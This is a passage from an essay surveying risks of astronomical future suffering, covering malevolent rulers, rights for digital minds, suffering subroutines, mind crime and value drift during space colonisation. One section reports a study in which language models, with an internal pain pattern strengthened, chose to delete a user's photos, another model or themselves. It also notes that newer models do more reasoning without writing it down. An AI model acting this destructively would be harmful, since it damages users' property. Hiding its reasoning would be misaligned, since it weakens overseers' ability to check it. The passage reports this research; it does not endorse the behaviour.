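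Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, study the danger from individual rulers. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of four traits: a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Mao and Stalin seem to fit this definition. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Such people may be overrepresented among leaders, because they often crave power and their traits may help them get it.

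In the past, a tyrant's death gave his subjects a chance of something better. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who could escape death by uploading his mind, and who controlled an obedient AI at least as powerful as a human mind. He might eventually rule the whole reachable universe, with nobody to restrain him. A tyrant within one digital civilization would have some of the same advantages. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulated minds, partly because a leader could think faster than everyone else and put temporary copies of himself in positions of trust.

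Screening candidates for power might help, but Althaus and Baumann note that a clever person can lie on current questionnaires. The most dangerous people have enough self-control to stay out of prison and may pose as selfless idealists. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent rulers worsen broader problems such as war and extremism, because the evidence is fairly weak. Political instability and ideology also contribute to atrocities. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

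A society could also create eternal punishment without a sadist in charge. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries that asked whether, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents endorsed creating hell, said that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. The figure was 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Many of these people might recoil from a real hell, but a minority of this size could matter in a civilization where creating one required only some hardware and a change in the law.

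The same essay attributes about 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. This suggests that free, democratic civilizations would be safer than dictatorships. However, the figures count only killings of human beings and leave out factory farming, which democracies practise on a vast scale. They may therefore show mainly that democracy protects those who can vote.

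### Slavery, farming and laziness

Slavery and factory farming show that ordinary people will tolerate enormous suffering when it is useful to them. In both cases, technology increased the scale of the harm. Sotala and Gloor note that better ships made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which sent close to 12 million Africans into slavery. They also cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. A more recent figure, from the essay on fanaticism, is that factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals each year. The difference is too large for growth alone to explain, so the newer figure probably includes farmed fish.

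The analogy with farming is imperfect, and the differences could make suffering either more or less likely. Many digital minds could describe their suffering and argue for their rights, which chickens can't do. Human slaves could speak too, though, and slavery persisted for thousands of years. Designers might be able to build workers that can't feel pain, which would be hard to achieve by breeding chickens. But they could also build workers that never complain, whether or not they suffer, so citizens couldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the workers were well.

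The decline of slavery is a reason for hope. Hanson attributes it to stronger states, fewer wars, better credit markets, growing wealth, automation and more complex jobs, along with moral censure. The only recent trends he can think of that favour slavery are that owners can more easily monitor slaves and prevent their escape. Both could go much further with digital minds. Factory farming has grown while slavery has declined, so history doesn't clearly predict whether the exploitation of digital minds would grow or decline.

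Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's reply to such pessimism, that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They cause suffering when it is the easiest way to get what they want, and better technology tends to offer easier ways that involve no suffering. Trucks replaced horses and mules, and machines reduced the demand for forced labour. Meat grown from cells could likewise reduce the demand for farm animals. Most people will also make a small sacrifice to reduce suffering. For example, some shoppers pay extra to avoid chocolate made with slave labour, and hardly any pay extra to get it.

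West's reply works best when suffering is a side effect of an inefficient method. If unhappy workers are the most productive, or a realistic game needs sentient characters, the option that takes the least effort still causes suffering. West acknowledges that his argument doesn't rule out massive future suffering. Technology can also make every option so cheap that people choose by taste or tradition. If animal meat and cultivated meat both cost almost nothing, a consumer who prefers animal meat has no financial reason to switch.

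West's reply fails altogether when suffering is the goal, as it is for a sadist or someone who wants to create hell. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that intentional harm will probably make up a growing share of all harm as technology advances, because people will eliminate more of the harm from accidents and natural causes. If so, West could be right that total harm will fall, even as the remaining harm becomes harder to prevent.

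### Rights for digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest two principles for the treatment of digital minds. If two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status whether they run on neurons or on computer chips. The same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence. Under these principles, nobody could justify enslaving an emulation of a human mind on the grounds that it is a copy or that someone paid to create it.

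The principles offer less protection to minds unlike any human. Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and that our duties to them might differ too. They warn against using our treatment of animals as a model. An owner could still exploit uncertainty about these duties by designing workers just strange enough to put their status in doubt.

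Equal rights would also require limits on copying. If every new mind received a vote and a basic income, citizens who could afford the most copies could win elections, and the payments would soon exhaust public funds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that parents could post a bond to cover a new mind's needs, the state could issue a limited number of permits, or a person and all their copies could be limited to one shared vote. They are discussing relations between humans and digital minds, but the bond would also help subordinate minds by making disposable workers more expensive to create.

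Rights to refuse a task and to leave would address captivity more directly. Bostrom suggests a minimal version, an "escape hatch" into death for minds whose lives have become permanently worse than non-existence. Hanson expects that ems would usually have a right to suicide, but his account also suggests a kinder option, retirement at a slower speed. Running an em costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so a worker that quit could live at a thousandth of its former speed for about a thousandth of the cost. A civilization could guarantee every mind this kind of retirement without spending much.

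These rights would be easy to evade if owners controlled copying. Suppose an em would agree to a miserable job only one time in a thousand, depending on small details of how the day had gone. The owner could start a thousand copies in slightly different circumstances, delete those that refused, and copy the one that agreed as many times as needed, so that every worker had consented. To prevent this, a right to refuse would have to include some control over one's own copies. Hanson's ems who can veto copies come closer to having that control, and he expects them to feel more strongly that they own their existence.

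Owners could also design minds that never wanted to refuse. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences to secure its consent, and compare this with genetically engineering children to hold certain values, which most people would find more troubling than teaching children those values. If the minds really enjoyed their work, there might be little suffering to prevent, though Bostrom adds that the arrangement could still be deeply objectionable on other grounds. A designer could also, by mistake, produce a mind that suffers but has no wish to leave.

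*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* recommends starting work on institutions to protect the rights of digital beings before AI greatly speeds up technological change, because later decisions may be rushed and hard to reverse. Political support for these rights may be limited, since Caviola and Saad's respondents expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within a decade of the first one's creation, but much less for granting them full civil rights. Digital minds that were protected but could not vote would depend on citizens' continued goodwill.

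A free civilization makes its own laws, so it could refuse to adopt any of these protections, and a later government could repeal them. An outside power could enforce them only by overriding the civilization's laws. Shulman and Bostrom offer an internal solution to a similar problem, how to protect humans when digital minds outnumber them. In their solution, a large majority of the digital minds would live well, want to preserve the arrangement, and design their successors to want the same. Founders of a free civilization who used this method to protect subordinate minds would be choosing some of the values of every later generation, which would bring the civilization closer to a designed society with fixed laws. They would also have to decide at the start which systems count as minds. If their definition were too narrow, their successors might uphold it and exploit the minds it left out.

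## Suffering in processes that nobody meant to be minds

A law can protect only the minds that somebody has recognised as minds, so it would miss suffering subprocesses, which go unnoticed inside larger computations. Reducing Suffering's *what are suffering subroutines* calls them "suffering subroutines" and explains that people who use the term usually mean components too simple to speak up for themselves.

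Such a component differs from a subordinate mind because nobody knows it is a mind. The owner of a digital worker knows that the worker has a mind, even if he doesn't care how it feels. An engineer who installs a program to allocate memory or steer a mining robot thinks of the program as equipment. If the program suffered, a right to quit wouldn't help, because nobody would think to offer it the choice. If the engineer discovered the suffering and kept the program running anyway, the program would then count as a subordinate mind.

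### From useful pain to hidden suffering

Sotala and Gloor note that pain guides behaviour. An animal that burns itself pulls away and is more careful next time. Because pain is the solution that evolved, they think it may be the simplest one. The argument assumes that the feeling itself guides behaviour, or at least always accompanies the signal that does. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) distinguishes felt pain from nociception, the mere detection of harm, which also occurs in animals that few people would call conscious. If detection is enough to guide a machine, an engineer can build it in without the feeling. The simplest solution for evolution may also not be the simplest for an engineer, because evolution could only modify animals that already existed.

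Designers may reuse whatever works, so a superintelligence might give its worker robots, or programs with no bodies, a capacity for pain because that was the most efficient way to control them. This assumes that pain depends on a pattern of processing, and that any machine with that pattern feels pain. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires life will reject this assumption.

Pain-like states might also appear without anyone copying them. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) compared the internal activity of 25 language models on sentences about pain with their activity on sentences about fear, anger, misfortune and other things easily confused with pain. Every model had a pattern of activity specific to pain, even those that had only been through the first, general stage of training. The pattern responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When the researchers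 artificially strengthened it in several models, those models chose to delete a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% normally. They did so even when they gained nothing by it, so Tagliabue and colleagues think the pattern disrupts the models' avoidance of harm more than it makes them try to escape.

The study leaves open whether the models feel anything. The models learned from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, so the result is only weak evidence about a program that learned to run a mine.

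Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that competition between the parts of an AI can be useful. For example, an AI studying string theory might set up several research teams and give more computing power to those with the best results. This is one reply to the objection that the parts of a well-designed system would be unfeeling components with nothing to compete over, because they all serve the same goal.

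Another reply is that consciousness may not require competition. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously in parallel, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. A stock exchange does something similar when it sends a new share price to thousands of trading programs. If broadcasting is all that consciousness requires, consciousness could be very common. A critic could equally conclude from the stock exchange example that broadcasting isn't enough.

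The argument's final step is that a system indifferent to suffering has no reason to avoid it. Humans evolved to feel empathy, but a singleton with no equals to cooperate with might feel none. This assumes that a mind can understand suffering without being moved by it. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, points to the many brilliant people who know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

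Engineers in a compassionate civilization could cause as much suffering as indifferent ones if they didn't know that a program could suffer, because they would still choose the most efficient program. If they did know, they might have a humane alternative. The dialogue suggests that an AI could motivate its research teams either with pleasure at each discovery or with temporary relief from discomfort. If both methods worked equally well, the AI could use pleasure without any loss of performance.

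### How much it takes to suffer

The simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more of them an indifferent system is likely to run. Sotala and Gloor add that suffering subprocesses may be less common if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, an idea they take from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* sets a similar condition, that a sufferer must be self-aware enough to recognise the pain as its own.

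The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect in a hypothetical civilization whose infrastructure runs 10²⁰ processes that detect and correct errors. Each row adds a requirement to those above it.

| Requirement for suffering | Assumed share of the row above that meets it | Sufferers |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that something is wrong changes the process's behaviour | (starting point) | 10²⁰ |
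| The process broadcasts the signal to many parts of itself | 1 in 10,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| The process represents itself as the one being harmed | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| The process belongs to a living body | None | 0 |

The strictest requirement rules out all digital minds, so the problem does not arise. The next strictest leaves ten billion sufferers, which is more than the number of people now alive but perhaps too few for an s-risk. The loosest requirement gives by far the largest number, but the processes it counts are so simple that each may matter very little.

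Reducing Suffering proposes a way to weigh such cases. Several concepts may fit a process P to different degrees, so its moral value is the sum of each concept's value multiplied by how plausibly the concept applies:

value(P) = Σ value(Cᵢ) × plausibility(P, Cᵢ)

For example, seriously frustrating an agent's goals might have a value of −100. An enemy in a video game has goals only in a very minimal sense, so killing it scores close to zero. If the plausibility were one in a million, the score would be −0.0001. But 10²⁰ processes with this score would total −10¹⁶, as bad as seriously frustrating the goals of 100 trillion full agents. This total depends on a plausibility that nobody knows how to measure and on the assumption that tiny harms add up without limit. Reducing Suffering leaves open whether enormous numbers of simple processes deserve a lot of moral weight or hardly any.

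### Why worker systems might have few pleasures

If worker systems can feel, they might have far more bad experiences than good ones. Sotala and Gloor use Fredrickson's theory to argue that such obedient workers might have little joy. A designer who knows in advance what a repair robot should do in a fire could build in fear to trigger that response.

Joy would be less useful, because a superintelligence that ran a command economy would already give its workers whatever their tasks required and would value their knowledge only as far as it helped them do their jobs.

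However, the more predictable the right response is, the less a machine needs an emotion to produce it. For example, a thermostat turns off a heater without fearing the heat. The argument is also weaker for systems that have to explore. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the neuroscientist V.S. Ramachandran's idea that people get a small burst of pleasure whenever they solve part of a puzzle, which keeps them working on it. An AI's research teams might need something similar, so Fredrickson's theory gives more reason to worry about systems that do maintenance than about those that do science.

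### Mind crime

Bostrom's term *mind crime* refers to creating and mistreating conscious beings inside an AI's own computations. Sotala and Gloor repeat his example of an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to study psychology or society, and then destroys them. The suffering is a by-product of the AI's search for information.

Many kinds of research could have this result. A scientist might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to find out how common intelligent aliens are. Tomasik also expects simulations in military planning. Just as some game-playing programs choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, a civilization might choose a strategy by simulating battles in realistic detail. Historical research could also create huge numbers of victims. A hypothetical historian who reran a century of war among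 a billion people ten thousand times, to see how often it ended differently, would create ten trillion lives.

In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky argues that the danger could arise from any serious attempt to predict people. The most accurate model of a person might be a simulation detailed enough to be a person itself. If asked whether it was conscious, a perfect model of Yudkowsky would give the same answer he does, for much the same reasons. An AI might consider millions of such models and delete each one that made a wrong prediction.

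Prediction doesn't always require this much detail. An insurer can forecast the number of car accidents in a city without modelling any driver's thoughts, and a superintelligence might find similar shortcuts for most questions about people. Yudkowsky anticipates a version of this reply, that a model full of abstractions and probabilities wouldn't be conscious, and answers that this would be very convenient but nobody knows it to be true.

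Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a test that an AI would apply to a model before running it. The test returns 1 for every person and either 1 or 0 for anything else, so a result of 0 guarantees that the model isn't a person. A test that always returned 1 would meet this definition but would rule out every model. Yudkowsky doesn't have a useful test, and asking an AI to find one could be dangerous, because the AI might simulate conscious beings while working out what consciousness is. Even a useful test wouldn't prevent all suffering, since a simulated mouse might suffer without being a person.

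Free civilizations would probably run more of these simulations than a hedonium project, because they would have more scientists and historians, and perhaps rivals whose actions they wanted to predict. A hedonium project could end most of its research once production began, though it might still simulate possible attackers.

### The machinery behind both arrangements

Hedonium needs probes to reach new stars, factories to convert matter, and systems for repair and defence, because it doesn't build or protect itself. Tomasik similarly argues that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would still need many intelligent and potentially sentient robots to run its factories, mines and energy collectors, as well as scientists and engineers to design them.

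In 2012, Carl Shulman, later Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, discussed this problem with a reader in the comments on his post about how quickly civilizations could spread. The reader worried that probes, if sentient, might feel as if they were starving to death when they ran out of energy, and that attack and defence could use up so many resources that total suffering would exceed happiness. Shulman replied that probes consist largely of engines, fuel and shielding, which leaves little room for computation, and that factories and weapons wouldn't do much computing for their size either.

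The reader accepted this about the machinery but not about the programs that manage it. A good control program would probably use error signals, such as a warning that a probe was low on energy, and might be sentient. Shulman answered that his conclusion would hardly change even if these programs suffered about as much as they could, because they would receive far fewer resources than the payload, the minds that the project exists to create. They would also run at higher temperatures, where computing takes more energy. The reader conceded that the payload's experiences would probably make up most of the total if the project created minds for their own sake.

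Whether suffering outweighs happiness depends heavily on the share of computation, s, that goes to infrastructure. Suppose each unit of computation in the payload produces one unit of happiness, and each unit in the infrastructure produces r units of suffering. The total is (1 − s) − sr, which is negative if r is greater than (1 − s)/s. If infrastructure takes 10% of the energy but uses only a tenth of this for computing, s is about 1%, and the infrastructure's suffering would have to be more than about 99 times as intense as the payload's happiness to outweigh it. If defence against rivals raised s to 20%, it would only have to be more than four times as intense.

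The same infrastructure could affect the two arrangements differently. Suppose, again for illustration, that each unit of computation produces 100 units of happiness in hedonium but only one in the ordinary lives of a free civilization, and that control systems produce 10 units of suffering in both. With s at 20%, the hedonium project scores 80 − 2 = 78 and the free civilization scores 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. Both contain the same amount of hidden suffering, so people who think happiness can't make up for severe suffering would see no advantage for hedonium in this example.

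Shulman's answer also leaves largely open whether an s-risk would occur. If a star could support 10²⁵ minds, 1% of its computation could support 10²³. Even if a billionth of this 1% went to processes in agony, the suffering could equal that of 100 trillion tormented minds.

### Who would notice?

A happy mind may contain parts that suffer, so asking the inhabitants whether they are happy wouldn't rule out suffering. Some philosophers are open to "hidden qualia", experiences in a person's brain that the person can't detect or report. Reducing Suffering illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the citizens of China use telephones to imitate a single brain. The brain might be happy and relaxed while the citizens were exhausted and miserable, and it would have no direct access to their minds.

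Citizens of a digital utopia could likewise depend on processes that suffer, either in their own minds or in the operating systems that run them. Reducing Suffering suggests that human-like minds may be especially risky because they contain fairly intelligent components. Hedonium might carry less of this risk because it would need fewer such components.

Investigators would also have trouble interpreting what they found. Suppose a learning program receives rewards between −8 and +5. Adding 10 to every reward would make them all positive, but the program might behave exactly as before, so a negative reward doesn't prove that the program is in pain. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) warns that a system may have learned from its training data to respond as though it had feelings, and that testing for suffering might cause it. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) recommends asking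 whether a system has states that work like pleasure and pain, which researchers can study without first settling whether it is conscious.

Researchers can already inspect some of a language model's internal activity. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that his team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted its focus away from fully understanding such models. He also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

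A free civilization would at least have members who could work on the problem. A researcher might develop a better theory of consciousness, find that a common control program met the theory's conditions for suffering, and persuade others to replace the program. But citizens who relied on cheap computing might prefer not to know, and private owners might refuse to let anyone inspect their machines.

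Controlled welfare production would have only the checks that its designer built in. A cautious designer could order the system to avoid every process that might suffer according to any leading theory. This could protect such processes better than a free society that never investigated whether they suffer. But if all those theories were wrong, the system would keep approving processes that suffered. The designer could guard against this by including independent inspectors with the power to revise the test for suffering and halt production. The design would then no longer be completely fixed, because the inspectors would have some control over it.

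## How competition could change what civilizations value

The founders of a free civilization might outlaw slavery and inspect their software for signs of suffering, and a million years later their descendants might care about neither. One possible cause is evolutionary drift, a change in a population's values that happens because some values spread faster than others, whether or not anyone chose it. The worry that drift would make free civilizations less humane has four premises:

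1. Civilizations, or groups within them, differ in their values, and new minds mostly inherit the values of whoever created them.
2. Some values lead their holders to multiply faster or gather more resources.
3. Selection has time to act before anything stops it.
4. The values that spread fastest include less concern for welfare.

If all four are true, most of the resources in space will end up with minds that care little about welfare. This would create an s-risk only if causing suffering helped those minds get something they want, such as cheap labour.

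How much competition changes a population's values depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose 1% of a population holds a value that makes that group grow 1% faster per generation than everyone else. After ten generations, the group is only 1.1% of the population. It reaches half after about 460 generations and 99% after about 920.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to predict how alien colonists would behave and whether astronomers would notice them. In his model, probes called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Colonists' values vary or mutate, each colony makes its own decisions, and an empty oasis goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson also assumes that colonization has gone on long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave.

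In these conditions, the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed form the frontier. Suppose a colony launches a thousand seeds and ten of them found new colonies. Its descendants are multiplying, so some of them could trade part of this growth for speed, perhaps by launching fewer seeds earlier. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until colonists have no growth left to trade, when on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another.

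Colonists at such a frontier value whatever keeps them there. Those who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values hurry to catch up instead of stopping to build lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He admits that he largely leaves out slower waves of colonists with different values, as well as property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies. These omissions matter for free civilizations because most of the settled volume would eventually lie far behind the frontier, where slower settlers could use the resources that the first wave had left.

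Selection could also favour restraint. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilizations don't survive long after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle the galaxy. Their argument is most plausible for civilizations confined to one planet, because a single war is much less likely to destroy a civilization that has already spread to many stars.

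*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers how selection could act on minds in a digital economy. In one of two scenarios, uploaded minds pay specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually to make decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals displace the minds that prefer to do these things themselves. The outcome could be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but the most successful do nothing except intense, repetitive work.

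Only the scenario with conscious workers could become an s-risk.

Bostrom warns that recent history is a poor guide to where competition leads. The economy has been able to grow faster than the population because most people don't try to have as many children as possible, and children take years to grow up. But the number of uploaded minds might double in days. Even expansion at the speed of light couldn't keep up with that growth. A civilization that had settled everything within 1,000 light-years would need at least 9,000 more years to increase its territory a thousandfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow that much in ten years.

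Art, jokes and games might survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Bostrom is doubtful, because digital minds may not need to attract mates and could hire auditors to verify one another's abilities directly. He argues that there is no strong reason to assume evolution will keep producing things that people value, but he doesn't claim that either scenario will happen.

### Eudaimonians against Locusts

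In a 2012 post on how quickly civilizations could spread, Carl Shulman mainly challenges the second premise. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand into an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to producing welfare.

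The Eudaimonians' probes would need to carry instructions for this later stage. But any probe that can cross space and build copies of itself already needs an AI, detailed star charts and extensive technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might add only a billionth to this data. Since data storage might be a small part of the probe, they might slow it by only a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years. Random variation in the distances between stars would make far more difference. The instructions could also be very short, such as an order to obey later messages from home.

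The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts would end while the gap between them was still tiny. If territory were endless, even a speed difference of one trillionth would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before.

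At first the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed, because reaching more galaxies would let them create more happy lives later. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, they would have less to gain from speed, and they would have no reason to burn the resources of the last galaxies they reached.

Shulman also thinks digital values would be much harder to corrupt than genes, because computers can compare several copies of the same data. For example, if each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, a probe that kept three independent copies and followed the majority would have about a three-in-a-trillion chance of a mistake there.

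Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives some physical support to Shulman's view. He notes that settlers in Hanson's model make short journeys, so selection acts over many generations, whereas probes that fly straight to distant galaxies need few generations. Frequent stops would also add little to their range. By his figures, a probe launched once at half the speed of light could eventually get about 4 billion light-years from home. With a stop every billion years to regain speed, it could get 7.5 billion light-years, and with continuous acceleration only 7.7 billion. At one generation per billion years, the group with a 1% growth advantage would need 460 billion years to become half of the population.

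Sandberg adds that dust and radiation limit how fast probes can safely travel. Once two rivals both reach the limit, neither has an advantage. Below it, the group with more resources can launch faster probes, whatever its values.

Hanson replied in the comments that Shulman's strategy could work for a group that controlled a large share of the original frontier, but it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another commenter pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

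A reader raised a more serious objection, that rich, happy lives would probably be harder to specify and less efficient to produce than hedonium. They might also be open to new local evolution, which could once again lead to more misery than happiness. Error-correcting codes can deliver the founders' instructions to another galaxy intact, but they can't control what a free society does after that. Finished hedonium has no children or ambitions, whereas the members of a free civilization will begin to have new ideas and create new minds as soon as it is running. The journey might take only a few generations, but a society of fast digital minds could go through millions around a single star.

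### Does concern about suffering slow expansion?

The Eudaimonians can postpone creating happiness, but it is less clear that a civilization can postpone preventing suffering. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) distinguishes selection between civilizations from selection within one. If a civilization fixes its values early, only selection between civilizations remains. Otherwise, Buhler expects selection within civilizations to matter much more, because there is far more room for it.

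In a later essay, Buhler argues that selection works especially strongly against concern about suffering, an effect he calls the Upside-focused Colonist Curse. To measure it, he defines an agent's *disvalue penalty* as the amount of disvalue, by its own standards, it would have to be responsible for to create as much value as it can. He compares agents with "humane values", who like pleasure and dislike suffering, with "positive utilitarians", who like pleasure and dislike nothing. If unrestrained expansion causes x units of suffering for every 10 units of value, the humane agents' penalty is x/10, while the positive utilitarians' penalty is always zero.

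In an invented case with x = 2, all-out expansion would create 1,000 units of value and 200 units of suffering. Positive utilitarians would score this as 1,000 and humane agents as 1,000 − 200 = 800. Spending a tenth of all resources on safeguards would reduce the value to 900 and the suffering to 45, for a humane score of 855, so only the humane agents would choose the safeguards. If this choice shrinks the humane group by 10% relative to its rival in every generation, and the two groups start out equal, the humane group will hold about 11% of the total after twenty generations.

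This outcome depends on the humane agents bearing the burden of safeguards throughout the race. Buhler gives several reasons why they couldn't leave this until the race was over, including the need to work out how to handle conflicts before they met anyone. They could do some of this work after launch, because messages travel faster than probes. If a probe flew at 99% of the speed of light to a galaxy a million light-years away, a message sent nearly 10,000 years after launch could still get there first. But a probe that accepts new orders might also accept forged ones.

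Another reason is that the expansion itself might involve subprocesses that suffer. Nobody could undo that suffering later, but there may not be much of it, since Shulman expects probes and factories to do little computing for their size. A comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* adds that a lot depends on whether civilizations can reach full technological development without creating suffering programs. If they can't, civilizations that refuse to create such programs will lose to those that don't refuse.

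Buhler's best reason concerns errors in the probes' goals. If the goals were slightly wrong, probes meant to create happiness could cause agony instead. Positive utilitarians would see this only as a failure to create value, but humane agents would consider it far worse. Humane agents would therefore have more reason to check the goals carefully before launch, when mistakes are easiest to correct. They couldn't put this work off, though they might need to do most of it only once.

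How much a single delay would hurt a humane civilization depends on how far away its rivals are. Suppose two civilizations a million light-years apart both expand at nearly the speed of light, and the humane one starts a thousand years late. The border where they meet would move only about 500 light-years in the rival's favour. If they were ten light-years apart, the rival would claim everything around the humane civilization before it began expanding. This disadvantage is therefore a much bigger problem for close neighbours, and for groups within one civilization, than for distant civilizations.

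Buhler also notes that people concerned about suffering tend to be sceptical about settling space. This may be true today, but it is weak evidence about digital minds in the distant future.

The curse could prevent some suffering, because threats to cause suffering work only on those who care about it. When a reader raised this point, Buhler agreed that suffering from conflict would be less likely if the winners were indifferent to suffering, but said this wouldn't apply to near misses or to suffering as a by-product.

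Buhler says he is deeply uncertain how strong the effect is. One commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* guesses that selection between civilizations is extremely weak and that selection within them is fairly weak. The commenter's only example is our own civilization, where the people trying to control advanced AI seem somewhat, but not drastically, more eager for power than average.

### When coordination helps and when it doesn't

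In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people often confuse two problems with competition. One is a race that leaves everyone worse off by their own standards. Suppose two civilizations compete for 100 galaxies and each burns 30 of them for speed, leaving each with 20. If they agreed to slow down and share, each could have 50. Both want such an agreement, but they may have trouble making it credible.

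The other problem is a contest that favours bad values even when agreements are easy to make. Carlsmith explains it through the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy their rivals' strategies. For example, a utilitarian can gather resources in the same way as a rival machine that only wants paperclips, then use them differently. The two could agree not to burn a galaxy for a 1% gain in speed, because each wants to use the galaxy for something. But Locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement, because they value the burning and the growth for their own sake.

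What Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons, in which colonists use up resources to spread faster, could start as a coordination problem and become a change in values. Early colonists who still had other uses for their resources would all gain from an agreement to slow down. If selection later left only colonists who valued speed for its own sake, nobody at the frontier would want such an agreement.

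Carlsmith lists other ways good values might be a handicap. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, and they may need to protect frail beings. They may also reflect for longer, or use more resources to ensure their successors share their values. Sometimes the most competitive strategy might itself involve suffering or tyranny. But Carlsmith admits it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the most advantaged rival from all possible value systems. Actual competition may never produce a true Locust.

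Carlsmith is also unsure that a world of Locusts would be as bleak as the name suggests. They would need to be highly intelligent and keep learning, since they would have to build spaceships and deal with clever rivals. If consciousness comes with any sufficiently sophisticated mind, they would be conscious. They might also be as varied as the species in an ecosystem. He is less confident that pleasure, beauty or love would survive, and he expects there would still be war. He suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature today.

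The possibility that Locusts would be conscious is only partly reassuring, because conscious Locusts could suffer. People who mainly want to prevent suffering might therefore prefer Bostrom's society of unconscious programs, even though it contains nothing good.

A commenter on the talk thinks defenders are about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and estimates that letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The 20% roughly corresponds to losing everything if attackers have the advantage and nothing if defenders do. It doesn't include any suffering that Locusts might cause in their own territory, where a strong defence would keep rescuers out. It also barely accounts for drift in values within a civilization, which defences against outsiders can't prevent.

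### Could competition favour kindness?

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge, who argued that defence has the advantage in space, disputes the fourth premise. He begins with plankton, which are extremely diverse even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. A simple theory of competition would predict that one superior species would replace all the others. But whenever one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, which reduces its advantage.

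Millidge thinks human values are also a product of harsh competition. A cooperating group is much stronger than individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured affection, which encourages people to help each other, and anger, which motivates them to punish cheats. Cultures then turned these feelings into ideals such as charity and justice. He expects a society of competing AIs might develop something similar.

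This would happen only under certain conditions. Many agents must have roughly equal power, benefit from trade, communicate well, and meet often enough to remember who cheated. They must also have limited foresight, so that they benefit from simple rules such as "don't steal". A mind that could always work out the best moment to betray its partners would have no use for such rules. Millidge acknowledges that digital minds might not meet these conditions. Some could become far more powerful than others, and some might merge instead of cooperating. Communication between stars would also be very slow.

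Even in the conditions that Millidge describes, this kind of competition mainly rewards kindness to those who can return a favour or punish a wrong. Subordinate minds have little ability to do either, and suffering subprocesses have none. Humans evolved in those conditions and still built factory farms. Competition also produced the capacity for pain in animals, which a designer would not want to repeat.

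### What a free civilization could prevent

A civilization's values can change through copying errors, learning and selection. Copying errors are the easiest to prevent. Bostrom suggests checking that each copy of a mind matches the original before running it, and encrypting self-replicating machines so that almost any random change would destroy them. A civilization could use these measures to make copying errors extremely rare without restricting what its citizens think or stopping them from deliberately making altered copies.

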